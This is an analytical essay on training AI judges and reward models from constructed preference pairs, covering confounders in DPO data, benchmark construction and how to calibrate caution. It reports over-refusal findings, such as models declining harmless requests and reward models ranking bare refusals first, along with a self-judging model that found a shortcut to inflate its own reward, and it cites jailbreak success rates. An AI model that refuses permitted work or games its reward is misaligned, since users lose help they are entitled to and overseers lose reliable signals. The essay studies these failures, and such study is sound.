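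Developers can remove a confounder they know about. Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of judgments where the first answer won and where the second won, so a judge could not gain by always choosing the same position. Differences in style are harder to balance because nobody has a complete list of them.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, show how much damage this may do. They trained models that answer users, not judges, with a method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO works on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It gives each answer the score

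β × log(probability under the model in training / probability under a frozen copy of it)

where β is a constant. It then applies the same pairwise penalty as before to the difference between the two scores. The model becomes more likely to write the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the size of each update again depends on 1 − P.

The team trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs of answers to the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, varying only where the pairs came from. They then tested the models on 100 harmful requests from a set designed to get past a model's safeguards. They counted an attack as successful when GPT-4o gave the reply the highest harmfulness score.

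| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Successful attacks, lowest to highest of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own answers, picked by a reward model | Worst of its own answers | 1% to 29% |
| Best answer from six models of similar size | Worst answer from the same six | 3% to 45% |
| Best answer from eleven models, including GPT-4o | Worst answer from the same eleven | 4% to 39% |
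| Better answer in an existing data set, labelled by people | Worse answer in that data set | 4% to 41% |
| GPT-4o's answer | The model's own answer | 30% to 66% |
| A larger model's answer | The model's own answer | 33% to 69% |
| Human-chosen answer from the data set | The model's own answer | 31% to 69% |

In the last three rows, the label depends only on where the answers came from, as it does in weak-model sampling. These rows had the worst results, and using GPT-4o to write the better answer did not help. The seven kinds of data gave nearly identical results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so those tests would not have shown the damage.

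The team concludes from two measurements that the models learned surface features that gave away an answer's source, but not much about safety. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the training penalty dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted features of a text, separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones with almost no overlap. When both answers came from the model itself, the penalty fell slowly and the classifier's scores overlapped far more.

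They could not identify these features. The attack success rate with human-chosen answers was 51 per cent. It was 49 per cent when they equalised average length, 60 per cent when they removed odd formatting, and 53 per cent in a third test that kept only pairs with equal relevance. A developer who balances length and formatting may therefore still leave a strong confounder in place.

Another possible explanation for the results is that DPO works better on text the model could have written itself, regardless of the confounders. The first three rows share a labelling method, and mixing in other writers made all six models less safe, but either explanation would account for that. This second explanation matters less for judges, since they don't learn to write the answers they compare. *More is Less* warns of a shortcut that judges could take, but it does not establish that they take it.

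Altered requests offer some protection because the same model writes both answers. However, the prompt for the rejected answer also tells the model that the answer should not suit the original request, and this instruction could leave its own traces in that answer.

The best safety results in *More is Less* came from pairs that were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. Very easy pairs seemed to encourage shortcuts, and very hard pairs may have had little difference in safety to learn from.

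### A direction without a stopping point

Even when the two responses in a pair differ only in the intended quality, a judge learns only which of the two amounts is better, not what amount is best. Suppose a response with three headings beats one with two. That label fits a scoring rule in which more headings are always better, but it also fits one in which three is ideal and every further heading makes the response worse.

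*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* describes an experiment that used DPO to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to prefer answers with three bold sections to answers with two. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Afterwards it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading.

The controls rule out a general effect of DPO. When the pairs preferred two sections to three, the average number of sections fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three sections, it stayed at 6.1. Training the model to imitate the three-section answers directly reduced the average to 4.4. Imitation moves a model towards the example, whereas preference training moved it in the direction from the rejected answer to the chosen one, and far past both.

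This is dangerous when the judge is assessing caution, because too much caution also makes an answer worse. Pairs that always prefer the more careful answer don't show how much caution is too much. A judge trained on them could learn to rank a page of warnings above a useful reply, and a model trained against that judge would be rewarded for writing the warnings. To teach the judge how much caution is best, the data would also need pairs in which the more careful answer loses because it is too cautious.

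The same study is also the strongest evidence that this often does no harm. After an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter model to answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3, an openly documented model with the same starting point, reached 63.0 using answers from much stronger models and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o. The benchmarks mostly tested knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, where more correct answers are better, so a model can keep moving in the same direction without going too far.

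A bigger difference in quality between the two answers did not always help. Gains levelled off once the average gap within pairs reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's 1-to-5 quality ratings. Two combinations of answer-writing models made the trained model worse than it had been at the start. In both, a model with 72 billion parameters wrote the chosen answers. The rejected answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters in one case and 14 billion in the other, both still much stronger than the model in training.

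The study's mathematical section helps explain when the method works. It considers a student that learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher. The useful part of the signal is

(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²)

where α_c, α_r and α₀ measure how closely the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student agree with the truth, with 1 as perfect agreement. If the student starts at 0.6, the second factor is 0.64. If it starts at 0.9, the factor is only 0.19. A good student therefore gets less from the same gap between its teachers.

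A second term works against this and comes from differences between the teachers that have nothing to do with the truth. The proof shows that this term is usually small when the model has many dimensions, because the teachers' errors rarely line up with the student's. The proof also relies on training stopping before the student absorbs those errors. The result is less reassuring when the teachers differ systematically in style, because it applies to teachers whose errors point in unrelated directions. The theorem is about a simple classifier, so it doesn't establish how often real models meet that condition.

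### What filtering does to the reasoning

Tone and caution can lose influence at another step in the Self-Taught Evaluator's training. Its developers discard any written judgment whose verdict disagrees with the label, whatever reasons it gives.

Suppose the chosen answer to a worried user is correct but curt, while the rejected answer is kind but solves a slightly different problem. In some of the judgments sampled for this pair, the judge may put correctness first and pick the chosen answer. In others, it may treat reassurance as this user's main need and pick the rejected one. The filter deletes every judgment that picks the rejected answer. Any remaining judgment that mentions tone either treats something else as more important or rates the curt answer as kind enough.

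The filter keeps judgments that relied on tone when tone happens to favour the chosen answer. If tone is unrelated to the label, however, the filter still favours judgments based on correctness, because they agree with the label far more often than judgments based on tone, which agree about half the time.

For example, say that 40 per cent of judgments rest on tone and half of them agree with the label, while 95 per cent of the rest agree. The shares that pass the filter are then

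tone: 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20

other reasons: 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57

Tone now decides 26 per cent of the kept judgments (0.20 out of 0.77). If the next judge reproduces that share and its judgments go through the same filter, the share falls to 16 per cent, and to 9 per cent after a third round. This happens even if each round restarts from the seed model, because the previous judge generates the text for each later round. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the verdict, as in *J1*, should also lower the share.

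This is an inference from how the filter works, and the percentages are invented. The effect would be weak if the two answers nearly always matched in tone, since few judgments would then depend on tone. The closest measurements come from judges trained on human labels.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. They split each expert's explanation into separate points and counted how many the judge also found. In one case, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the answer the expert had picked. o3 found three of the expert's four points, including the length limit and the missing product name. o3-mini found none and instead praised the answer's emoji and layout.

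When training rewarded only correct verdicts, the judge's reasons came to agree less with human reasons. That judge recovered about 25 per cent of the experts' points, compared with 37 per cent for a judge also rewarded for matching their reasons. An answering model trained with the second judge improved by 7 per cent on creative writing. These results support the idea that selecting by verdict loses some of the reasoning people care about, but they don't isolate tone or caution, and the training used reinforcement learning, not the filter.

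A correct verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning because a judge has only two verdicts to choose from. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading judges often reached the correct verdict with a flawed critique. This happened in 26 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a smaller judge. Such mismatches were very uncommon in mathematics, where a model can rarely guess the answer. A filter based on verdicts therefore lets through a lot of poor reasoning.

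In the same study, wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, which supports the filter because discarding them should lose little of value. But "wrong" there meant disagreeing with people who had read both answers and could take tone into account. Labels assigned by construction involve no such reading. When a judgment disagrees with one, the judge may have made a mistake or noticed something the label doesn't reflect.

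*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers related evidence from a setting where a stronger model supplied the reference verdicts. Judges that wrote out their reasoning became effective for training other models only if they had learned from the stronger model's reasoning as well as its verdicts. Constructed pairs come with no such reasoning.

Developers could test the filter using judgments they already generate. They would compare how often tone or caution was the stated reason for the verdict in the kept and discarded judgments. People would then need to read a sample of the discarded ones to find out how many were mistakes and how many gave good reasons for preferring the other answer.

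## What benchmark scores show and what they hide

In five rounds of training without human labels, the Self-Taught Evaluator's score on RewardBench rose by almost 13 points. RewardBench is a set of requests with two answers each, and a judge's score is the percentage of pairs in which it picks the better answer. To build it, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs with a definite reason to prefer one answer, such as a bug or a false statement in the other, and had people verify the choice. A perfect score is therefore possible in principle, unlike on a test of taste, where people disagree.

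The overall score is an average over four categories, and Wang and colleagues report each of them.

| Category | What usually separates the two answers | Seed model | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | A strong model wrote one and a weaker model the other | 97.6 | 96.6 | −1.0 |
| Chat Hard | One follows the request, the other looks good but doesn't | 58.9 | 84.2 | +25.3 |
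| Safety | One refuses and the other complies, with one clearly right | 69.2 | 91.5 | +22.3 |
| Reasoning | One is correct code or mathematics, the other has a fault | 78.5 | 81.0 | +2.5 |

Chat Hard and Safety account for 97 per cent of the improvement. The two headline scores are also calculated slightly differently. The trained judge's 88.3 is the plain average of the four categories, while the seed model's 75.4 also includes its result on some older sets of human preferences, at half weight. Averaging only the four categories gives the seed model a score of about 76 and reduces the gain to 12.3 points.

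The judge's Reasoning score rose only slightly, even though every training request came from WildChat's "reasoning" category. The type of flaw in the losing answer seems to matter more than the category of the request. The losing answer in the training pairs addresses a slightly different question, while the one in RewardBench's Reasoning pairs addresses the right question but contains a bug or a faulty step. When Wang and colleagues instead trained the seed model on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, its Reasoning score rose to 83.0. The judge trained on altered requests did reach 83.9 in its third round, but it then fell back.

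A second judge was trained from the same seed model on HelpSteer2, a set of answers that people had rated. After four rounds each, the judge trained on constructed pairs scored 87.7 and the HelpSteer2 judge scored 87.0. The whole lead comes from the Chat Hard category, where they scored 80.3 and 77.2. They nearly tied on the other three categories, with averages of 90.2 and 90.3. Whether this result shows that constructed pairs are better than human labels therefore depends on what Chat Hard measures.

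### Agreement with people

Wang and colleagues also tested their judge against human opinion on MT-Bench and HelpSteer2. For MT-Bench, people had compared chatbots' answers in short conversations, and the team measured how often the judge agreed with them, excluding ties. For HelpSteer2, the team used pairs of answers held back from training and counted the answer with the higher total rating as better.

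| Round | RewardBench | MT-Bench | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 75.4 | 77.8 | 65.5 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 78.9 | 70.8 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 77.5 | 71.4 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 71.0 |

A sceptic would say that the judge got better at RewardBench's kind of question but no better at predicting which responses people prefer. Its RewardBench score rose in every round, but its agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench rose by 1.1 points overall. That is less than the 1.5-point gap between its best and worst rounds, and in round four its agreement was lower than the seed model's.

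Noise in human labels may partly explain why the judge gained less on HelpSteer2 than on RewardBench. Lambert and colleagues estimate that disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on several older preference sets to 60 to 70 per cent. If disagreement capped HelpSteer2 at, say, 80 per cent, the judge would have gained 5.5 of the 14.5 points available, or 38 per cent. On RewardBench, which has no such cap, it gained about half of the points available. The cap of 80 is a guess, but any realistic cap would bring these two shares closer together. MT-Bench may also have had little room for improvement, since GPT-4 scored only 79.1 there.

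The HelpSteer2 gain is hard to dismiss. It grew in each of the first four rounds, and the figures are averaged over both answer orders and three repetitions. The judge was not trained on any of HelpSteer2's human ratings, so it learned to recognize something people value from the constructed pairs.

It is less clear what the judge got better at. HelpSteer2's annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A judge that had only become better at noticing wrong or irrelevant answers would agree with their totals more often. The annotators didn't rate tone or caution separately, although these may have influenced the helpfulness ratings. The gain is therefore evidence of better judging, but it doesn't show that the judge improved on qualities its training pairs left out.

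### When the test resembles the training pairs

Of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, 419 (92 per cent) come from a test called LLMBar. Zeng, Yu and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) to test whether judges notice that an answer has failed to do what the user asked, even when it is otherwise attractive.

The largest group has 134 pairs, each built from a request and a closely related one from the same collection with a different meaning. A fairly weak model answered the original request. The losing answer was a good answer to the related request, written by a stronger model or a person. For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 altered the request and ChatGPT answered the altered version.

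Together these make 226 pairs, almost exactly half of Chat Hard. In each, the losing answer responds to a similar but different request. The Self-Taught Evaluator learned from pairs made in essentially the same way. In another 47 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the losing answer on instructions to be unhelpful, which is also a familiar way to construct pairs.

The score is still informative despite this overlap. LLMBar is harder than the Self-Taught Evaluator's training pairs because the better writer usually produced the losing answer, whereas one model wrote both answers in the training pairs. For the deliberately difficult part of LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues also collected eight verdicts on each candidate from judges based on ChatGPT, and discarded the candidate if most verdicts were right. They then checked the remaining candidates by hand, and experts agreed with the final labels 94 per cent of the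 time. A judge that had learned only to recognise traces of the recipe would struggle on such material.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of training sources also suggests that constructing training pairs the way a benchmark does isn't enough to raise a judge's score. Pairs built by altering requests from the "reasoning" category raised the Chat Hard score from 58.9 to 70.6, but pairs built from WildChat's coding requests, apparently by the same method, lowered it to 55.9. Perhaps the coding pairs taught the judge to compare programs, while Chat Hard consists mostly of general requests.

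LLMBar may partly measure a judge's priorities. Without special instructions, GPT-4 picked the right answer in 64.2 per cent of the neighbouring-request pairs. When Zeng and colleagues added a few general rules to its prompt, including one to put honest execution of the request first, the figure rose to 78.7 per cent. The model had not changed, so it must already have been able to detect many of the failures but had given them too little weight. Training on altered requests could teach a judge the same priority.

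That priority is often right, but it causes problems when the question is about tone. Zeng and colleagues name an engaging tone as one of the qualities that can mislead a judge into picking the wrong answer, so a judge scores higher on their pairs by discounting it. A judge with a high Chat Hard score may therefore ignore tone even when both answers follow the request and differ only in tone.

### The same construction in a newer test

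The method carried over into RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025. A judge now chooses among four answers in most of the test, so guessing scores 25 per cent. One of its six subsets, Focus, has 495 requests and follows LLMBar, with answers to altered versions of each request as the three losing answers. The Factuality subset includes answers from models told to make subtle mistakes, which is the inserted-error method. (Another subset, Ties, tests choices among equally good answers.)

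Most requests in RewardBench 2 come from unreleased WildChat conversations. The training data of a judge trained on altered WildChat requests would therefore resemble the benchmark's Focus subset in both source and construction.

Models had nearly solved Focus when the test came out. Seven of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored above 96. One of them, a reward model with 4 billion parameters, scored 96.6, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.5 when prompted to act as a judge. But Gemini scored higher than the small model on following precise instructions (61.9 to 46.3) and on mathematics (89.8 to 73.2). A small model can evidently become very good at recognising an answer to the wrong request without being a good judge in general.

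Averaging Focus with other results can hide this. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) usefully divides judges' scores into "preference" and "correctness" tasks, but it counts Focus as a preference task. The judges it compares include JudgeLRM-7B and RM-R1-7B, both trained by reinforcement learning to reason before giving a verdict.

| | JudgeLRM-7B | RM-R1-7B (Instruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 46.8 | 85.3 |
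| Agreement with people's votes | 60.2 | 57.1 |
| Average of all seven preference tasks | 59.4 | 62.1 |
| Average without Focus | 61.6 | 58.2 |

RM-R1 has the higher preference average of the two judges only because of the Focus subset, in which every request has an objectively right answer. Without Focus, the other judge has the higher average.

### A judge of image descriptions

Lin and colleagues built their training pairs using inserted errors for open questions and majority answers for short ones. The full results of their image judge therefore help test whether a judge improves at assessing the qualities that differ between the responses in its training pairs.

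Training started from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open Meta model that accepts images, and used 100,000 questions from a public collection. The model judged each pair of responses in both orders, and a pair entered the training data only if both verdicts matched the label. In the first round 19 per cent of the data passed this filter, and by the fourth 43 per cent did.

| Benchmark and category | Before training | After four rounds |
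|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench: general requests | 0.297 | 0.503 |
| VL-RewardBench: hallucination | 0.304 | 0.514 |
| VL-RewardBench: reasoning | 0.549 | 0.596 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: general requests | 0.590 | 0.591 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: knowledge | 0.506 | 0.556 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: reasoning | 0.517 | 0.531 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: safety | 0.317 | 0.329 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: visual questions | 0.565 | 0.689 |

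The gain on visual questions fits the construction as well as the gain on hallucination does, because the short-answer pairs resemble such questions.

General requests on VL-RewardBench fit this pattern less well. The judge's score on them rose by 69 per cent, the same relative gain as on hallucination, the fault that the developers had inserted. Lin and colleagues report only 40.9 per cent for hallucination because they divided the gain by the final score instead of the starting one.

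They take this as a sign that their pairs reflect real human preferences, since the category draws on WildVision, a record of people's choices in actual use. But its other source, VLFeedback, consists of feedback from AI models, so part of the gain may be closer agreement with other models.

The general score on Multimodal RewardBench, which stayed at 0.59, is just as hard to interpret because it averages correctness and preference over images from two sources. Correctness rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on one source and fell from 0.58 to 0.52 on the other, which Lin and colleagues suspect contains a wider range of images than their training data. Because these changes cancelled out, the flat score is not evidence that the pairs had no effect on preference.

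The results also varied between rounds. The hallucination score was 0.529 in round two, 0.426 in round three and 0.514 in round four. When scores can swing by ten points, a one-point rise in safety is not evidence of improvement, and even the large gains are uncertain by several points. The team also used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop training, which tends to make the final scores slightly higher than they would be on new material.

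The researchers built a second set of short-answer pairs using the known correct answers instead of the most common ones. The judge trained on this set did about 9 per cent worse on reasoning and visual questions, partly because more of the pairs based on the most common answers had passed the filter. A gap remained when they equalised the amount of data. They suggest that a correct label doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In their example, the judge favours an answer mainly for its style and misses a transcription error in one of the descriptions.

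In their limitations section, they say they chose to leave out toxic and biased answers, and they think reliable safety judging would need adversarial examples and specialised testing. They also list "nuanced preference judgments" among the abilities that improved less. As a remedy, they propose several specialised judges, each trained on its own constructed data, with a router that sends each case to the right one. To train a judge of nuanced preferences this way, somebody would still have to build the pairs and know which response in each was worse.

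### Correct answers and human votes

Meta's researchers reused the Self-Taught Evaluator's pairs for two further judges. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 17,588 of them with 4,141 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. Its judge, EvalPlanner, writes a plan for assessing answers to the request before it sees them, then carries out the plan. Training used DPO to favour plans and reasoning that led to the labelled verdict over ones that didn't.

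EvalPlanner scored 93.9 on RewardBench, above the 90.0 then listed for the Self-Taught Evaluator. Reasoning improved most, from 88.4 to 95.5, as expected from the added mathematics. But a version trained on only 2,500 mathematics problems also scored 90.5 overall, up from the seed model's 84.0. Careful checking evidently helps on much of RewardBench, and a judge can learn it from pairs that look nothing like those in the benchmark's Chat Hard category.

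Saha and colleagues' other tests show a weakness in the Self-Taught Evaluator that RewardBench had hidden. On JudgeBench, which contains difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, it scored 48.3, while an untrained Llama model of the same size scored 50.3. These scores count only verdicts that are right whichever response comes first, so guessing would give about 25. On RM-Bench, which combines subtle errors with misleading differences in style, it scored 73.6 and the untrained model 64.9. The training seems to have made the judge harder to distract, but no better at finding mistakes in a strong model's answers to hard questions.

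None of these tests measures what people prefer. The most useful comparison for that comes from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has one part for correctness and another for human votes. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own questions. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes 16,038 such comparisons among 20 models. Whitehouse and colleagues, whose J1 judges were trained on nearly the same pairs as EvalPlanner, used about 10,200 of these comparisons.

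| Judge | Human votes | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| EvalPlanner, 8B | 55.5 | 53.0 |
| J1, 8B | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| EvalPlanner, 70B | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| J1, 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 68.0 | 76.5 |

Training 70-billion-parameter judges on constructed pairs raised their correctness scores by 4.5 to 7.2 points but left their agreement with people about the same. J1's 0.4-point gain in agreement with human votes is within the sampling error expected from 10,200 comparisons. Its largest correctness gain was in mathematics, from 73.1 to 86.0, which is consistent with the 5,000 mathematics pairs in its training data.

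Noise in the votes explains some of this contrast. Even DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored only 68.0 on the votes, so a 70-billion-parameter judge had little room to improve. But J1 closed 67 per cent of the gap to DeepSeek-R1 on correctness and 19 per cent on human votes. DeepSeek-R1 is not an upper limit, and the gap on human votes is so small that the 19 per cent is a rough figure. The difference is still wide enough to suggest that J1 learned more about correctness than about preference from the pairs.

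Among the smaller judges, J1 with 8 billion parameters gained 3.9 points on human votes and 4.5 on correctness, so constructed pairs can improve agreement with people when the seed model is weak. A small model probably misses many obvious errors that voters notice, and learning to catch them helps on both tests. EvalPlanner was trained on the same kind of pairs but got slightly worse on both, so the training method matters as well as the data.

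Arena votes also don't show why people preferred an answer. The flat score at 70 billion parameters could therefore come from a judge that learned nothing about tone, or from one that improved on some qualities and got worse on others.

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude from RewardBench's Chat Hard and Safety categories that J1 beats DeepSeek-R1 on questions without a checkable answer. The Arena votes are a more direct test of this claim, and on them DeepSeek-R1 leads 68.0 to 66.3. Half of Chat Hard is built the same way as most of J1's training pairs, so I would not treat the category as a measure of open-ended preference.

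RewardBench was also no longer much help in ranking these judges. J1 scored slightly lower on it than EvalPlanner, 93.3 to 93.8, even though Whitehouse and colleagues had used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to keep. J1 scored higher than EvalPlanner on all five of the other tests they report.

### Label-free judges in 2026

Other systems have since scored far higher than these judges on the correctness tests. The *Open Rubric System* (2026) reached 93.3 on JudgeBench, compared with J1's 60.0, using an existing 120-billion-parameter model that was given written criteria but not trained as a judge. With a larger model, it scored 90.7 on RewardBench 2, where the best earlier system in its comparison scored 84.1. Much of the difference must come from the newer underlying models. The older results remain useful because they compare a judge with its own seed model, which isolates the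 effect of training on the pairs.

Developers still train judges without human labels, and some now have the model produce the whole curriculum. In *J-Zero* (2026), one model invents tasks, solves them and judges the solutions. In some of its training pairs, the answer from the solving role is automatically labelled as the better one. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the two answers, it preferred the one labelled better in more than 60 per cent of cases in every round.

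*J-Zero* calls these labels reliable, which is a strong word given that chance would give 50 per cent. They are right more often than wrong, and that can be enough to learn from. But another language model checked the labels, so the result doesn't establish that people would agree with them. The judge also improved on RM-Bench, which rewards judges for not being swayed by style. That resistance is useful for judging correctness, but it isn't evidence that the judge can tell good style from bad.

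Other recent methods replace the constructed label with the judge's own verdicts. *ConsistRM* (2026) rewards a judge for consistency across its verdicts and critiques, and reports better results than the judges it was compared with. Rewarding consistency can remove random errors, which should help on almost any test, but it can't correct a stable preference. If a seed model reliably favours an answer with four disclaimers, its repeated verdicts will agree, and training will strengthen that preference.

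Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe a more direct form of this problem in *RecurSE*. Their model is both the judge and the checker whose scores provide the training reward. It could raise its own reward through a shortcut that involved copying the judge's verdict, so they had to separate the checker's score from the text of that verdict. They report that their judge then improved, and that answer pairs it selected helped train other models. Closing the shortcut makes the reward harder to inflate, but the checker's standards for good tone or sensible caution still come from the model itself.

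## Tone and caution

Caution improves a response only up to a point, as we saw with the drowsy driver's question, and the same is true of many aspects of tone. The best amount depends on the request.

### A scale of caution

An answer's caution could be rated from 0, for no warnings, to 10, for little else. The best level for a mild headache is 3, which means giving a dose limit and a line about when to see a doctor. For chest pain it is 8, because the answer should open by treating the pain as a possible emergency.

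Suppose a developer creates the worse answer in each training pair by removing warnings from the original. This lowers the caution level of a headache answer from 4 to 1 and that of a chest-pain answer from 8 to 4. The original is better in both pairs, so both labels are correct. But the labels also fit the rule "more caution is better", and a judge that has learned this rule will prefer an overcautious headache answer at level 9 to one at level 4.

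Adding more pairs made by stripping warnings doesn't show where the best level of caution lies, because such pairs set only lower limits on it. If an answer gets equally worse with each step away from the best level, in either direction, the more cautious of two answers is better only when the midpoint between their levels is below the best level. For a question about a headache, if an answer at level 4 beats one at level 1, the best level must be above 2.5, and if 3 beats 0, it must be above 1.5. A best level of 10 satisfies all such limits. An upper limit requires a pair in which the more cautious answer loses. If 4 beats 9, the best level is below 6.5, and if 3 beats 5, it is below 4.

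Some of the labels will also be false. Suppose the best level of caution for the headache answer is 3 and the model's original answer is at 9. Removing every warning takes the answer to 0, which is closer to the best level, but the recipe still labels the original as better. A model that is usually too cautious would produce many such pairs.

The judge also has to learn that the best level changes with the request. The table compares the right choice with the choices that two simple rules would produce.

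| Request and levels | Better answer | "More is better" picks | "Closest to 5" picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache, 4 or 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Chest pain, 8 or 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Headache, 9 or 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Headache, 8 or 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Chest pain, 8 or 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 |

The last two rows offer the same two levels, but the correct choice is reversed, so no rule that ignores the request can get both right. To correct the judge, a developer needs matched requests like these, with some losing answers that err in one direction and others that err in the opposite direction.

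Before labelling response pairs for caution, somebody must decide what level of caution each request needs and how bad it is to miss that level in each direction. Suppose a question about chest pain needs level 8, and the two answers are at levels 7 and 10. If every step counts equally, the level 7 answer is better because it is one step away rather than two. If one step too few is as bad as three steps too many, the level 10 answer is better. A doctor and a developer might reasonably choose different ratios, and a recipe for creating pairs by stripping warnings doesn't supply one.

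*Safety for Whom?* (2026) gives an example of such decisions for refusals. A generator writes two requests about the same topic. The model should answer the one that asks for facts, history or an explanation, and refuse the one that asks for something like propaganda or incitement. Under the written rules, subjective discussion alone does not justify a refusal. The generator aims for 40 per cent clear cases, 40 per cent borderline and 20 per cent mixed. Once people have chosen the boundary, a model can easily produce these requests. The answers still need checking, and an early version of the data included replies to the harmless requests without any test of whether they were refusals.

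### Over-refusal

*Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program.

Three test sets from 2023 and 2024 shaped how developers measure this. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble unsafe requests. OR-Bench is larger, and *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses its hard subset of about a thousand harmless prompts along with its separate toxic prompts. CoCoNot covers requests that a model should not simply carry out, such as those that would violate someone's privacy. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a later test, TwinPrompt (2025), which pairs harmful prompts with benign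 ones.

Results on one test don't predict results on another. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compared five models on OR-Bench and XSTest and warns that a model can look well balanced on one test and refuse far too much on the other.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions for a robot that looks after patients, and on harmless counterparts. On average the models refused 11.9 per cent of the harmless instructions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5 per cent. How often a model refused harmless instructions was almost unrelated to how often it carried out harmful ones (a correlation of −0.10), so at least in this narrow setting, a model could be safe without refusing too much.

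Training can still raise both kinds of refusal together. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) reports that training vision-language models on safety preference pairs can raise over-refusal above the base models' level. The cause may be that the more careful answer usually wins in those pairs, but other features of the training could have the same effect.

Over-refusal tests also miss most of the scale of caution. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if its opening resembles a standard refusal, whatever comes next. A headache answer at level 9 would pass this test because it answers the question before giving far too many warnings.

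*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a finer, five-step scale that runs from a direct answer, through hedged or partial help and plain refusal, to replies that refuse even safe related requests or scold the user. Even on this scale, the headache answers at levels 4 and 9 would probably fall within the first two steps.

### What a high safety score reflects

The 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list for RewardBench 2 score between 88.1 and 96.9 on safety. The 450 safety prompts come from CoCoNot, and the team kept the test conservative in areas where users might disagree about what a model should do, so the high scores come mainly from cases with a settled answer.

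The format makes the scores even less informative about over-refusal. Each item has four responses, and the correct one is the only one that does not comply, so a judge that always picked the noncompliant response would score 100. The original RewardBench is better in this respect because the correct response in its safety pairs is sometimes to refuse and sometimes to comply, but those are clear cases too.

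Judges agree much less on borderline cases. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compared two judges from different model families, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, on the same replies. Their estimates of over-refusal correlated at 0.990, but their estimates of harmful compliance in borderline replies correlated at only 0.356. A refusal is easy to recognize, but judging whether a borderline reply gives too much help requires a standard, and the two judges apparently applied different ones. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* also cites 2026 work in which judges of harmfulness came close to chance on replies to deliberate attempts to get past a model's safeguards (red-teaming).

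In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people on this middle ground. They gave 480 participants harmless or harmful motives for asking neutral-sounding questions, such as a request for classic jokes. Each participant rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The replies ranged from a bare refusal to a full answer, and included "partial compliance", which gives general information without usable details.

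Participants liked full answers best and partial compliance second. Partial compliance lowered measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a bare refusal did. Five reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked bare refusals first when the prompt stated a harmful motive.

This doesn't prove that the reward models were wrong. Participants preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with bad intentions, so their satisfaction doesn't show how cautious a model should be. Partial compliance is also deliberately vague, and the model never tells users that it is holding something back, so a judge has a fair reason to mark it down.

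The reward models' disagreement about requests that look harmful is harder to explain away. Two of the models ranked full compliance first regardless of the stated motive, while others ranked it lower. These models cannot all assess caution well, even if they all score well on clear cases.

### Expressed uncertainty

Hedging with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" is also a form of caution, and its value depends on whether the answer is right. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a plain correct answer should rank at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a plain wrong one.

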